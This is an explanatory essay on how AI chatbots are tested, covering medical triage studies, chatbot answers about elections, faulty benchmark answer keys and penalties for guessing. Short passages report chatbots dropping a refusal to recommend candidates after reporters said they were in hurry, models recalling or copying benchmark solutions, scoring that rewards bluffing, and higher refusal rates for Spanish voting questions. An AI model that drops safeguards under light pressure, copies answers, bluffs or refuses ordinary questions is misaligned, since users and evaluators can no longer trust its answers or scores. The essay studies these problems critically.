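Of the free-text answers to patient-style messages, 60% made more urgent care depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. A doctor on the telephone would do the same and then wait for a reply. In this test, the grader scored the model's first reply as if it were the final advice.

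Fraile Navarro and colleagues caution that they can't show that the models gave the same advice in both formats and only the grading changed, because they collected new answers for each format instead of regrading the old ones. A model may have given different advice when it had to choose a letter. Asking for free text first and then for a letter in the same conversation would help separate the two explanations.

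The problem of converting free text doesn't explain the original 52% either, because ChatGPT Health chose its own letters and the prompt defined each one. Some of its explanations warned users to seek emergency care sooner if, for example, vomiting persisted, but it still recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours rather than going to the emergency room now.

### Doctors who disagree with the answer key

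The Mount Sinai team thought the emergencies were beyond dispute. Ramaswamy told reporters that "any doctor" would send such a patient to the emergency department. A physician on the Australian team disagreed about the asthma patient and would have accepted less urgent care.

This physician read a sample of 24 answers without seeing the AI graders' labels, then reviewed 15 contested ones again. The physician agreed with at least one grader every time about what the model had recommended, but agreed with the Mount Sinai answer key about the right level of care in only 6 of the 15 cases. Much of the apparent disagreement over how to read the answers was therefore about medicine. The physician also rated 20 of 23 answers as safe.

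One doctor's opinion doesn't overturn the answer key, especially since the team deliberately filled the sample with difficult cases. Three doctors had agreed closely on the original letters and could cite published guidelines. But all four doctors were judging work for a study they co-wrote. Independent emergency physicians would make a better panel for the disputed cases.

The 52% depends heavily on the asthma patient. The Mount Sinai team justified the D partly by the raised carbon dioxide, but kept the D in the version without that result. If that version is excluded, ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in 18 of 48 responses, or 38%. If both asthma versions are excluded, it missed 5 of 32, or 16%. Those five are hard to excuse, because the laboratory results in the message met the definition of ketoacidosis.

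A different panel might also have been stricter. The key accepted either C or D for appendicitis and for bleeding in the upper digestive tract, among other conditions. When both were acceptable, ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent one 73% of the time. If a stricter panel had required the emergency room for some of these patients, the number of misses would have gone up.

A later study, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, suggests that newer models still miss some urgent breathing problems. Each model gave 50 responses to high-risk respiratory questions, and the number under-triaged was 4 for ChatGPT-5.5, 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The questions and scoring differed from those in the earlier study, so these figures can't show how much ChatGPT has improved since January.

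### What happened when people asked

None of these tests involved a person deciding what to tell a chatbot. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Oxford experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they all agreed on the right level of care for each.

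The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups. Three groups each used one 2024 model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and could talk to it for as long as they liked. The fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, significantly less often than the group without chatbots. The models alone chose the right level of care in only 56.3% of cases, compared with 20% expected from guessing. People using them chose correctly in less than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the group without chatbots.

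Part of the loss happened before the models could give good advice. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the participant had started by giving incomplete information. In 7 of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model," Bean told Riddle.

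People also had trouble using the advice they got. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and about a third of these were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39% were correct, so they picked out the good suggestions only slightly better than chance.

The models made mistakes that had little to do with the user. Two participants sent very similar messages describing symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave a person in the UK part of an American phone number to call, and then Australia's emergency number.

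Tests with simulated patients didn't predict these problems. When GPT-4o played the patients, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. The scenarios that were difficult for real people weren't reliably difficult for GPT-4o. This is also a reason for caution about the Australian rewrites, which sounded like patients but included every relevant fact, as many real patients would not.

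Ramaswamy and colleagues cite the Oxford study to support their claim that ChatGPT Health would do worse with real users. The study shows that people can get much less out of a model than the model's own score suggests. But it tested different models on different cases, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT Health would do worse, or by how much.

Riddle reports that OpenAI responded to the Oxford study by saying the researchers had used an older version of ChatGPT and the company had since addressed some of the concerns. The models are old, and newer ones have more medical knowledge, but the biggest losses in this study came from what people left out and what they did with the advice. To prevent those losses, a newer model would have to ask better questions and explain its advice more clearly. Bean and colleagues say it's unclear whether progress on medical benchmarks will carry over to real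 users.

The product has also changed. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) covers the announcement of Health in ChatGPT, a dedicated space for health information. Medical records could supply facts that people forget to mention, but also more normal results of the kind that ChatGPT Health treated as reassuring in January.

### User, model or product?

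The users in the Oxford study contributed to the wrong answers, and one seems to have deliberately withheld information to test the model's suggestions. But most people who leave out a symptom don't know that it matters, which is why doctors learn to ask about symptoms. Missing information is a good excuse for a poor answer to a single message, but a weaker one after a conversation in which the chatbot could have asked for it.

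The models could usually name a relevant condition when they had all the facts, but they were worse at judging how urgently someone needed care. ChatGPT Health had a similar weakness with its two difficult emergencies. It could identify early ketoacidosis and still choose the wrong letter. It got stroke and the other textbook cases right every time, which refutes the broad claim that it couldn't recognize emergencies. But if the answer key is right, it was clearly unreliable with the asthma patient.

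A company that offers a chatbot to people without medical training has to expect incomplete messages. By that standard, the chatbots in the Oxford study failed as products, because people did no better with them than with their usual sources. The physician Robert Wachter told Riddle that the advice from such tools is "substantially better than nothing". That may be true, but the people in the comparison group had a search engine.

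The company can also change instructions that users never see. Fraile Navarro and colleagues put a long instruction before the patient-style messages, asking the model to think like an experienced clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how urgently it needs attention. GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90% accuracy, compared with 74% for its free-text answers without the instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 81% to 67%. They ran each model only once with the instruction, but the results suggest a company would have to test such a fix on its own product.

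The most useful experiment on ChatGPT Health has not yet been done. OpenAI says the product works through follow-up questions, so a fair test would let it ask them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that every model could get the same facts by asking for them. Such a test would show whether ChatGPT Health asks the right questions. Finding out whether people can answer them and act on the advice would take another experiment like the one at Oxford.

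## Chatbot answers about voting: was the right product tested?

The Australian researchers tested other models through APIs because they couldn't use ChatGPT Health. Election researchers have often used APIs too, even to study chatbots that anyone can open in a browser. The companies have objected that voters never see the API versions. In 2024 that objection was right about two products and only partly right about two others.

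### The 2024 test

In January 2024, the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news site Proof News and a research group at the Institute for Advanced Study, gathered more than 40 election officials and other experts to judge five AI models' answers to 26 questions a voter might ask. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that a majority of the judging team rated 51% of the 130 answers inaccurate.

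GPT-4 answered that a voter could wear a MAGA hat to the polls in Texas, where the law forbids it. Meta's Llama 2 described a way for Californians to vote by text message, but none exists. All five models gave wrong answers about voter registration in Nevada. Four of them gave a deadline weeks before the election, although Nevada has allowed people to register on election day since 2019. Francisco Aguilar, Nevada's secretary of state, said that anyone who relied on such an answer near election day "would have never voted".

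According to Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries*, testers counted an answer as inaccurate if it provided "misleading or untrue information", so one bad detail could make a long answer count as inaccurate. They avoided trick questions and took many questions from election offices' FAQ pages. But Proof News acknowledged that its 26 questions were not a representative sample of what voters ask. The test is good evidence that these models often got ordinary questions wrong, but weak evidence that half of all voters would get a wrong answer.

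Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the analysis "meaningless" because the testers had used APIs. He wrote that Llama 2 was for developers, and that when Meta put the same questions to Meta AI, its consumer chatbot, most responses sent users to official sources. Google also said that its API might behave differently from its chatbot. Anthropic was planning a pop-up to direct voters to a nonpartisan website, and said the pop-up would not appear through the API.

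Proof News replied that developers build apps on these APIs, so voters may be using the models without knowing it. Two web services, Perplexity Labs and Poe, were using Llama 2. This reply answers the charge that the results were "meaningless", but it also changes the claim, because the results become evidence about apps that other companies had built on Meta's model, not about Meta's own chatbot.

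In March, Proof News put six of the questions to each of four free consumer chatbots. Its article *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Meta AI always linked to a federal government website and that Gemini always suggested a Google search. Meta and Google were therefore right that the API test had not shown what their users would see. The companies had prevented wrong answers by keeping the models from answering. This protected voters but told them very little, and it did not change the original finding about the models.

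ChatGPT and Claude did answer, and both now got the Texas question right. ChatGPT still didn't mention same-day registration in Nevada, while Claude mentioned it but linked to a website that doesn't exist. Neither sent users to the voter information sites that OpenAI and Anthropic had promised. Anthropic blamed "a couple of bugs" for the delay.

Proof News compared these answers with the earlier ones from the API and found some improvement. But the API test used GPT-4 and Claude 2, while the retest used ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Proof News had also sent the companies the same questions a month earlier as examples of failures, so the companies could have fixed the answers. To measure how much the consumer product itself contributed to the improvement, a tester would have to ask the same model the same questions through both the API and the consumer product on the same day.

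### Seven products in 2026

Companies later relaxed some restrictions. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, described Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude as answering more questions about the midterm elections. A voter who would have got a stock reply from Gemini in 2024 could now get a wrong answer.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a much larger test of seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample contained a wrong or outdated factual claim. The errors in 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, for instance into missing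 a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

The seven products differed widely, so their average error rate is a poor guide to the one a voter actually uses. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers a third of the time, Copilot a quarter of the time and ChatGPT a tenth of the time. If each product contributed equally to the sample, the other four must have averaged about 7%.

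A product can also avoid errors by declining to answer. In three states, the researchers asked some questions in both English and Spanish. They got a refusal, an error message or no answer to 32% of the Spanish voting questions and 14% of the English ones. A low rate of wrong answers is therefore hard to interpret without the refusal rate.

According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting, Anthropic's Michael Aciman said the researchers had done part of their work through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had separately found Claude's API and web answers comparable.

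Aciman pointed out a possible flaw but didn't show that it caused any errors. In one example, the registration deadlines Claude gave for a Michigan congressional district were later than the real ones. A safeguard that sent the voter to the state's website might have prevented the harm, but one that only blocked dangerous requests would not have. Anthropic could have strengthened its case by naming the missing safeguard and testing the same questions on the Claude website.

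The nonprofit's reply is stronger because the nonprofit tested the objection. Its strength depends partly on how many questions were compared. With only 30 questions, for example, a drop from ten errors on the API to six on the website could easily be chance, yet a true drop from 33% to 20% would matter to voters. The nonprofit would need to publish both sets of answers to settle the point. Using APIs may also have distorted the ranking of the products if the researchers tested some through APIs and others through a browser.

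OpenAI objected to a different test, in which NPR reporters posed as three New York voters (a liberal, a conservative and an independent) and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. After the reporters said they were in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but not to the independent. OpenAI's Nate Evans said the experiment "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT.

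That would be a good objection if NPR had been estimating how often ChatGPT recommends candidates, but NPR was testing whether the refusals would hold. Saying you are in a hurry is not an elaborate trick. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, said that if there is a rule against recommending candidates, "it has to work every time".

Aciman said that requests for advice on how to vote appeared in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one week of September. NPR's situation may therefore be rare, but the figure is irrelevant to Claude's errors about deadlines. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, which could be checked only by testing it again. Meta said it had spent more than $30 billion on safety and security over ten years, and SpaceX, which makes Grok, did not respond.

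### Right one day, wrong the next

Even an accurate test of the right product can be out of date by the time anyone reads it. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which it published in October 2026, covers their answers to 22 questions on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

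Despite the title, Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases. In one, a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. Full Fact also found that some chatbots presented old information as current, and several gave the rules for one part of the UK as though they applied everywhere. A chatbot that gave the wrong region's rules every day would be consistent, so consistency alone is a poor reason to trust an answer.

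A chatbot's answer can change overnight for several reasons. The model may answer differently by chance, or its search may find different web pages. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, point out that a model's training ends well before polling day, so it has to get current facts about a race from the web. The company may have changed the product, as Anthropic did when it updated the default instructions on the Claude website to improve responses to requests for voting advice. The correct answer may also have changed because a deadline has passed or a court has altered a rule.

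Asking once a day can reveal a change but can't separate these causes. To separate them, a tester needs several runs on the same day, a record of the pages the model found, and a dated answer key. Fortune (2025) describes a team at MIT that put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily before the 2024 US election and collected more than 16 million responses. Even with that many responses, which can show when the models' behavior shifted, the researchers would still need other information to explain why.

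People can easily mistake changed behavior for lost ability, as many readers did in the 2023 dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers. In their talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor said they had found no evidence that the model had lost capability, only that it responded differently to certain prompts. Likewise, a chatbot that gives the right registration deadline on Sunday and a wrong one on Monday is unreliable, but it may still be able to find the deadline.

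### What a test has to record

Anyone repeating a voting test needs to know exactly what was tested, and *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) gives an unusually full record. In mid-June 2026, the researchers collected 2,400 answers about elections in ten US states for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. They name each model's version, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and publish every question in English and Spanish. They queried five of the models through an API, with web search on, the temperature at the provider's default and the location set to the relevant state. Each question started a new conversation, with no account or memory.

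Each of those details could change an answer. Without search, a model relies on its training data, which may predate the current rules. Without a location, it may lack the information needed to give the right state's rules. A real user's saved history might also affect the response.

The record should also state what counted as a correct answer. De la Fuente and colleagues classed 29% of the English answers to ordinary voter questions as incomplete, outdated or inaccurate, about twice the nonprofit's 13.9%. Most of the gap comes from answers that were accurate but left out something a voter would need, such as a required step. Only 12% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate. The similarity between 12% and 13.9% may be a coincidence, because the studies used different questions and products, and de la Fuente and colleagues chose states where the rules were changing or in dispute.

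They asked each question only once. As with the car wash screenshots, one run is weak evidence of whether a model usually gets a particular question wrong, but 150 different questions can still give a fair estimate of its average on questions like these. GPT-5.5 answered 89% of the English questions accurately and completely, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, a difference of eight answers that could easily be due to chance. Sonnet 4.6 scored 64%, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

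Meta did not offer comparable API access, so the researchers typed their questions into its consumer chatbot by hand. The chatbot had the lowest English score, 61%, and twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. De la Fuente and colleagues warn against comparing this score directly with the others. Still, Meta had complained in 2024 that testers should use the product the public uses, and these researchers did. A consumer product does not necessarily do better than a model reached through an API.

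### When an API result still counts

An API result is direct evidence about an app that passes questions to the same model with the same settings and adds nothing that affects the answer. It is weaker evidence about the model maker's own chatbot, and how much weaker depends on what the chatbot adds. Gemini's redirect in 2024 replaced the model's answer, so API errors were almost no evidence of what Gemini's users saw. A pop-up that only offers another source would leave a wrong answer on the screen.

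Researchers can best compare the API with the public chatbot by putting a sample of the same questions to both on the same days. If the error rates are close and the sample is large, they can reasonably use the API for the thousands of questions that are too many to type by hand. They would need to repeat the comparison after any major update. If a company then objects that its safeguards were missing, it should be able to say which safeguard would have changed which answers.

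Tests run through an API can also be easier to repeat than tests of a consumer product such as ChatGPT, which can change within a week without a change of name. Proof News recorded that it had tested GPT-4-0613, the June version from the 2023 dispute, so other researchers could test the same version for as long as OpenAI offered it.

Neither route shows what voters ask or how often they get a wrong answer. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2023 that finding this out requires observing real use, and that AI companies should publish transparency reports. Anthropic's figure of 0.01% is a small example of what such a report could include. The share of answers that give a wrong deadline would be more useful, but someone would first have to check the answers.

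## Wrong answer keys and the scoring of guesses

Anyone who checks chatbots' answers about voting needs an answer key, and answer keys contain mistakes too. Apple's impossible river-crossing puzzles had no correct answer, and doctors disagreed about how urgently the asthma patient in the ChatGPT Health test needed care. Two of the best-known AI benchmarks had disputed or faulty grading on roughly one item in six. Most benchmarks also score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model can raise its score by guessing.

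### Questions that models had to fail

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions, mainly in mathematics and the sciences. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI created it because leading models were scoring above 90% on popular older benchmarks. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions. According to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, the prizes were $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

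Writers could submit a question to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) only if leading models had failed it. Expert reviewers then rated the questions but did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

The filter also raised the proportion of questions with wrong answers. If the writer's answer is wrong and a model gives the right one, the model appears to have failed and the question gets through. Suppose that specialists write 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and that models can solve 80% of the rest. The filter then keeps only 190 of the 950 sound questions. If no model repeats a writer's mistake, the filter keeps all 50 faulty ones, and the error rate rises from 5% to 21% before the reviewers begin.

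### Three estimates of the error rate

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, noticed strange questions while testing its tools on the exam. It used one of its agents and outside experts to audit the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images, and published the results in July 2025. According to Ríos's summary in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

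One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the key gave oganesson. Scientists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms and predict that it would be a solid. Another question asked how long a single-dose ampule of medicine stays usable after it is opened in a sterile environment, and the key gave one hour. FutureHouse read the pharmacy standard as allowing an hour for vials but requiring staff to use an ampule immediately. If that reading is right, a model that answered "immediately" lost the point for giving the correct and safer answer.

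The exam's makers, Phan and colleagues, responded with their own review, in which experts disagreed with the key on about 18% of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and on 15.4% of questions overall. The 18% rose to 25% when one expert's objection was enough to flag a question. So the rule for counting objections may explain most of the gap between the makers' figure and FutureHouse's, although the two reviews covered somewhat different questions.

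A rule that counts an answer as wrong whenever a single expert objects can make a good key look bad. Suppose three experts review each question, and each independently raises a mistaken objection 10% of the time. Even with a perfect key, at least one expert would object to 27% of the questions, but two or more would object to only about 3%. A majority rule, however, will miss an error that only one specialist knows enough to spot.

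The makers also defended the 18% as similar to the disagreement on other expert-level benchmarks, and said that doctors often disagree about complex cases. That may be true, but the reviewers' instructions called for questions with an "objectively correct, univocal answer". A question on which qualified people disagree doesn't meet that standard, even if one of them is right.

The answer key was good enough to show that models were weak in 2025, but these errors make it a poor way to compare the strongest models now. The best model in the original paper scored 8%. Even if it had answered every disputed question correctly and received no credit, its corrected score would have been only about 23%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. Disputed answers could account for as many as 15.4 of the 25.8 points it lost.

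The makers spent about a year cleaning the questions for a revised version called HLE-Rolling. In a September 2026 note, Scale Labs acknowledged a "noise ceiling" on the original set. A refined set, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a guide to the model rankings of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes half as reasoning questions and half as knowledge questions. Each model gets one attempt at each question, and another language model compares its response with the answer key.

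Scores on the old and new sets are hard to compare. Correcting a key will usually raise a strong model's score, but the makers also replaced some easy questions while preparing HLE-Rolling, which would lower it. A model could therefore score the same on both sets even though the key had improved a great deal.

### Fifty wrong answers in a thousand

Suppose 5% of the answers in a 1,000-question key are wrong (an illustrative figure, not an estimate for HLE-Diamond). A model that answers every question correctly will score 950. A second model correctly answers the 950 questions the key has right, but gives the key's wrong answer on 30 of the other 50, perhaps because it learned the same popular misconception as the question writers. It scores 980 and ranks above the first model.

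A third, more ordinary model shows what happens if its maker complains about the key and rechecks only the questions it missed:

| The model's answer | Number | Points from the original key | Points after rechecking misses | Points after rechecking everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and the key is right | 760 | 760 | 760 | 760 |
| Wrong, and the key is right | 190 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, but the key is wrong | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
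| Wrong, and matches a wrong key | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Wrong, and differs from a wrong key | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 775 | 805 | 790 |

Every correction the maker finds is genuine, but the new score is 15 points too high because nobody looked for credit the model didn't deserve. The audit also makes the answer key look worse than it is. The key is wrong on 35 of the 225 misses, or about 16%, but its true error rate is 5%. Comparing 805 with a rival's uncorrected score would be even more misleading.

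The best remedy is to have experts check every answer without knowing how any model responded. Checking a random sample of the apparent successes takes less work, but the sample has to be large. Only 15 of the 775 successes in the example are undeserved, so a sample of 100 would contain about two.

### Coding tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks taken from real open-source projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the project's code. Hidden tests, which serve as the answer key, then check the change. OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and it became a standard measure of coding ability.

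By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were the cause. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks so flawed that even the most capable model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

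That is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, and faulty tests are probably much more common among those.

In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task's tests required a new function called `get_annotation`, a name the description didn't mention. A programmer who fixed the problem but chose another name would have failed. In 26 other tasks, the tests checked for work that nobody had requested. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics program, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed because of the other two.

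If nobody could pass those 82 tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above a model at 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that this setting might have been added in a particular release of the software. The model had apparently learned about the solution in training. OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory.

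OpenAI's audit was one-sided in the same way as the invented maker's. It did not recheck the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently, where a lax test might have let a bad repair through. OpenAI also sells the models that the faulty tests marked down, although its evidence about memorization counted against its own scores too. That evidence justifies retiring the benchmark. The audit doesn't show that models program better than their scores suggest, because faulty tests lowered the scores and memorized solutions raised them.

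OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. This time the reviewers also looked for tests that were too lenient. Human engineers named overly lenient tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, more than twice the share that OpenAI's AI reviewers found.

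A model that passed every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70%. The best model had already scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those passes could be due to lenient tests, and others may be due to copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

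### What a guess is worth

Under the usual scoring, a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with no idea of the answer to a four-option question can expect a quarter of a point from guessing and nothing from saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring encourages models to bluff. They asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three answered, but none gave the right title or year.

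Kalai and colleagues propose telling models in advance how confident they should be before answering, and setting the penalty to match. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − t(1 − p), which simplifies to p − t. So answering pays only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points:

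| Chance of being right | Expected points from answering |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 |
| 60% | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 |
| 25% | 0.25 − 2.25 = −2 |

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each know the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions. One declines to answer the remaining 300, while the other guesses and gets 30 of them right. The model that guesses wins by 730 to 700 under the usual scoring. Under the new rule, it loses 3 points for each of its 270 mistakes and scores −80, while the model that declined still scores 700.

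Penalties also make errors in the answer key lower scores further. When the key rejects a correct answer, the model loses 4 points, the 1 it should have earned and the 3 deducted as a penalty. With the same 50 errors in the key, the perfect model in the earlier example would score 800 out of 1,000 instead of 950. Anyone who wants to use penalties to discourage guessing needs to correct the key first.

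A model also has to judge its chances of being right well and act on that judgment. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) first measured how confident the open model Gemma 27B was in its answers, then allowed it to decline. With no stated threshold, Gemma became more likely to decline than to answer only when its confidence fell below about 39%. Gemma responded to a stated threshold, but gave its own confidence only about two-thirds of the weight it should have. A test with a stated threshold of t = 0.75 therefore measures both how much a model knows and how well it follows instructions about risk.

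### Leading models that guess and leading models that decline

Artificial Analysis tracks guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test that launched with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Among the questions a model did not get right, the test's "hallucination rate" is the share it answered wrongly instead of declining or answering partially.

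Late in 2026, leading models differed widely in how often they gave a wrong answer, rather than holding back, when they lacked the right one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a rate of 4% for two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and the medium-effort setting of Gemini 4 Carbon. In November the firm reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrong. That is roughly 57% of the questions it didn't get right, and few people would guess from that rate alone that it led on both accuracy and net score.

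A hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions a model gets right, including its lucky guesses. The small model LFM3-1.7B had a rate of 8%, so it rarely gave a wrong answer when it didn't have the right one, but the rate doesn't measure how much it knew. In the spring, The Decoder had reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model at that time, 57%, but also a hallucination rate of 86%.

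A model can have a high hallucination rate without guessing recklessly. AA-Omniscience's net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50% under the rule from Kalai and colleagues. Suppose a model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers, and its confidence is well calibrated. If it answers every question, it can expect 60 right and 40 wrong, for a net score of 20 and a hallucination rate of 100%. If it declines every question, both figures are zero. Someone who wants a best guess would prefer that the model answer, but someone who will act on the answers without checking them may prefer that it decline.

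### Declined questions and rejected answers

An honest "I don't know" is not a wrong answer, since it asserts nothing about the question that could be false. It can still support a complaint that a system is unreliable if the system declines too often to be useful. A quiz app whose chatbot declined half the questions would be a bad product. But for a hospital pharmacist checking how long an opened ampule is safe, a confident mistake would be far worse than having to look up the answer.

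Whether the model was right to decline depends on how often its answers would have been correct. A tester can find out by asking the same questions again and requiring an answer. If the use calls for 75% confidence and the forced answers are right 40% of the time, declining was the correct choice, though the results are also evidence that the model is weak on the subject. If they are right 95% of the time, the model can answer the questions and declines too readily for that use. The usual scoring gives the model zero in both cases.

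A right answer that doesn't match the key shouldn't count as a failure, because the key is only someone's attempt to record the right answers. Anyone who blames the key should have to show the mistake with evidence that would convince an expert who hadn't seen the model's answer. The evidence easily meets that standard for the oganesson question and for the coding task whose description left out a function name that any competent programmer would have needed.

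The questions in FutureHouse's middle group, where the answer depends on interpretation, are harder to score. A tester could accept more than one answer to them or leave them out of the score. Either is reasonable if the tester decides before seeing which models would gain and applies the same rule to every model.

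## Moving goalposts: a bet on image generation and a claim about Erdős problems

Agreeing on the scoring in advance also makes it harder for either side to change the standard later. In June 2022 Scott Alexander, the blogger who reran Marcus's GPT-3 questions, made a public bet about AI image generators with Vitor, a commenter on his blog. They fixed the questions, the number of attempts, the pass mark and a judge, but people still argued about a llama's tail. A claim that OpenAI staff made about Erdős problems in October 2025 had a simpler problem, the meaning of the word "open".

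### Five pictures for $100

OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which had just come out, made attractive pictures but often combined their parts wrongly. When Alexander requested a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, most of the shapes and colors appeared, but not in the right arrangement. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, the ability to combine parts in the way a sentence describes. Alexander expected a few months of ordinary progress to fix most of these mistakes. Vitor thought DALL-E 2 made them because it lacked an "actual internal world model", and that fixing them might be as hard as building human-level AI.

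Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, reprints the terms. On 1 June 2025, they would give five prompts to the best image model either of them could get access to:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library, and on her shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
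- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- in pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if at least three prompts each produced at least one image that was correct "in every particular". Gwern, who had argued that one working prompt is enough to prove an ability, would judge any disagreement.

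The bet allowed ten tries per prompt, so it tested capability rather than reliability. If each image independently had a 10% chance of being right, the chance of at least one success in ten tries would be 65%, and the chance of passing the three or more prompts Alexander needed to win would be about 77%.

### Victory after three months

In September 2022, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had passed the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Another Google model, PARTI, had passed two and got a third right on its eleventh image, which Alexander counted as a miss because the limit was ten.

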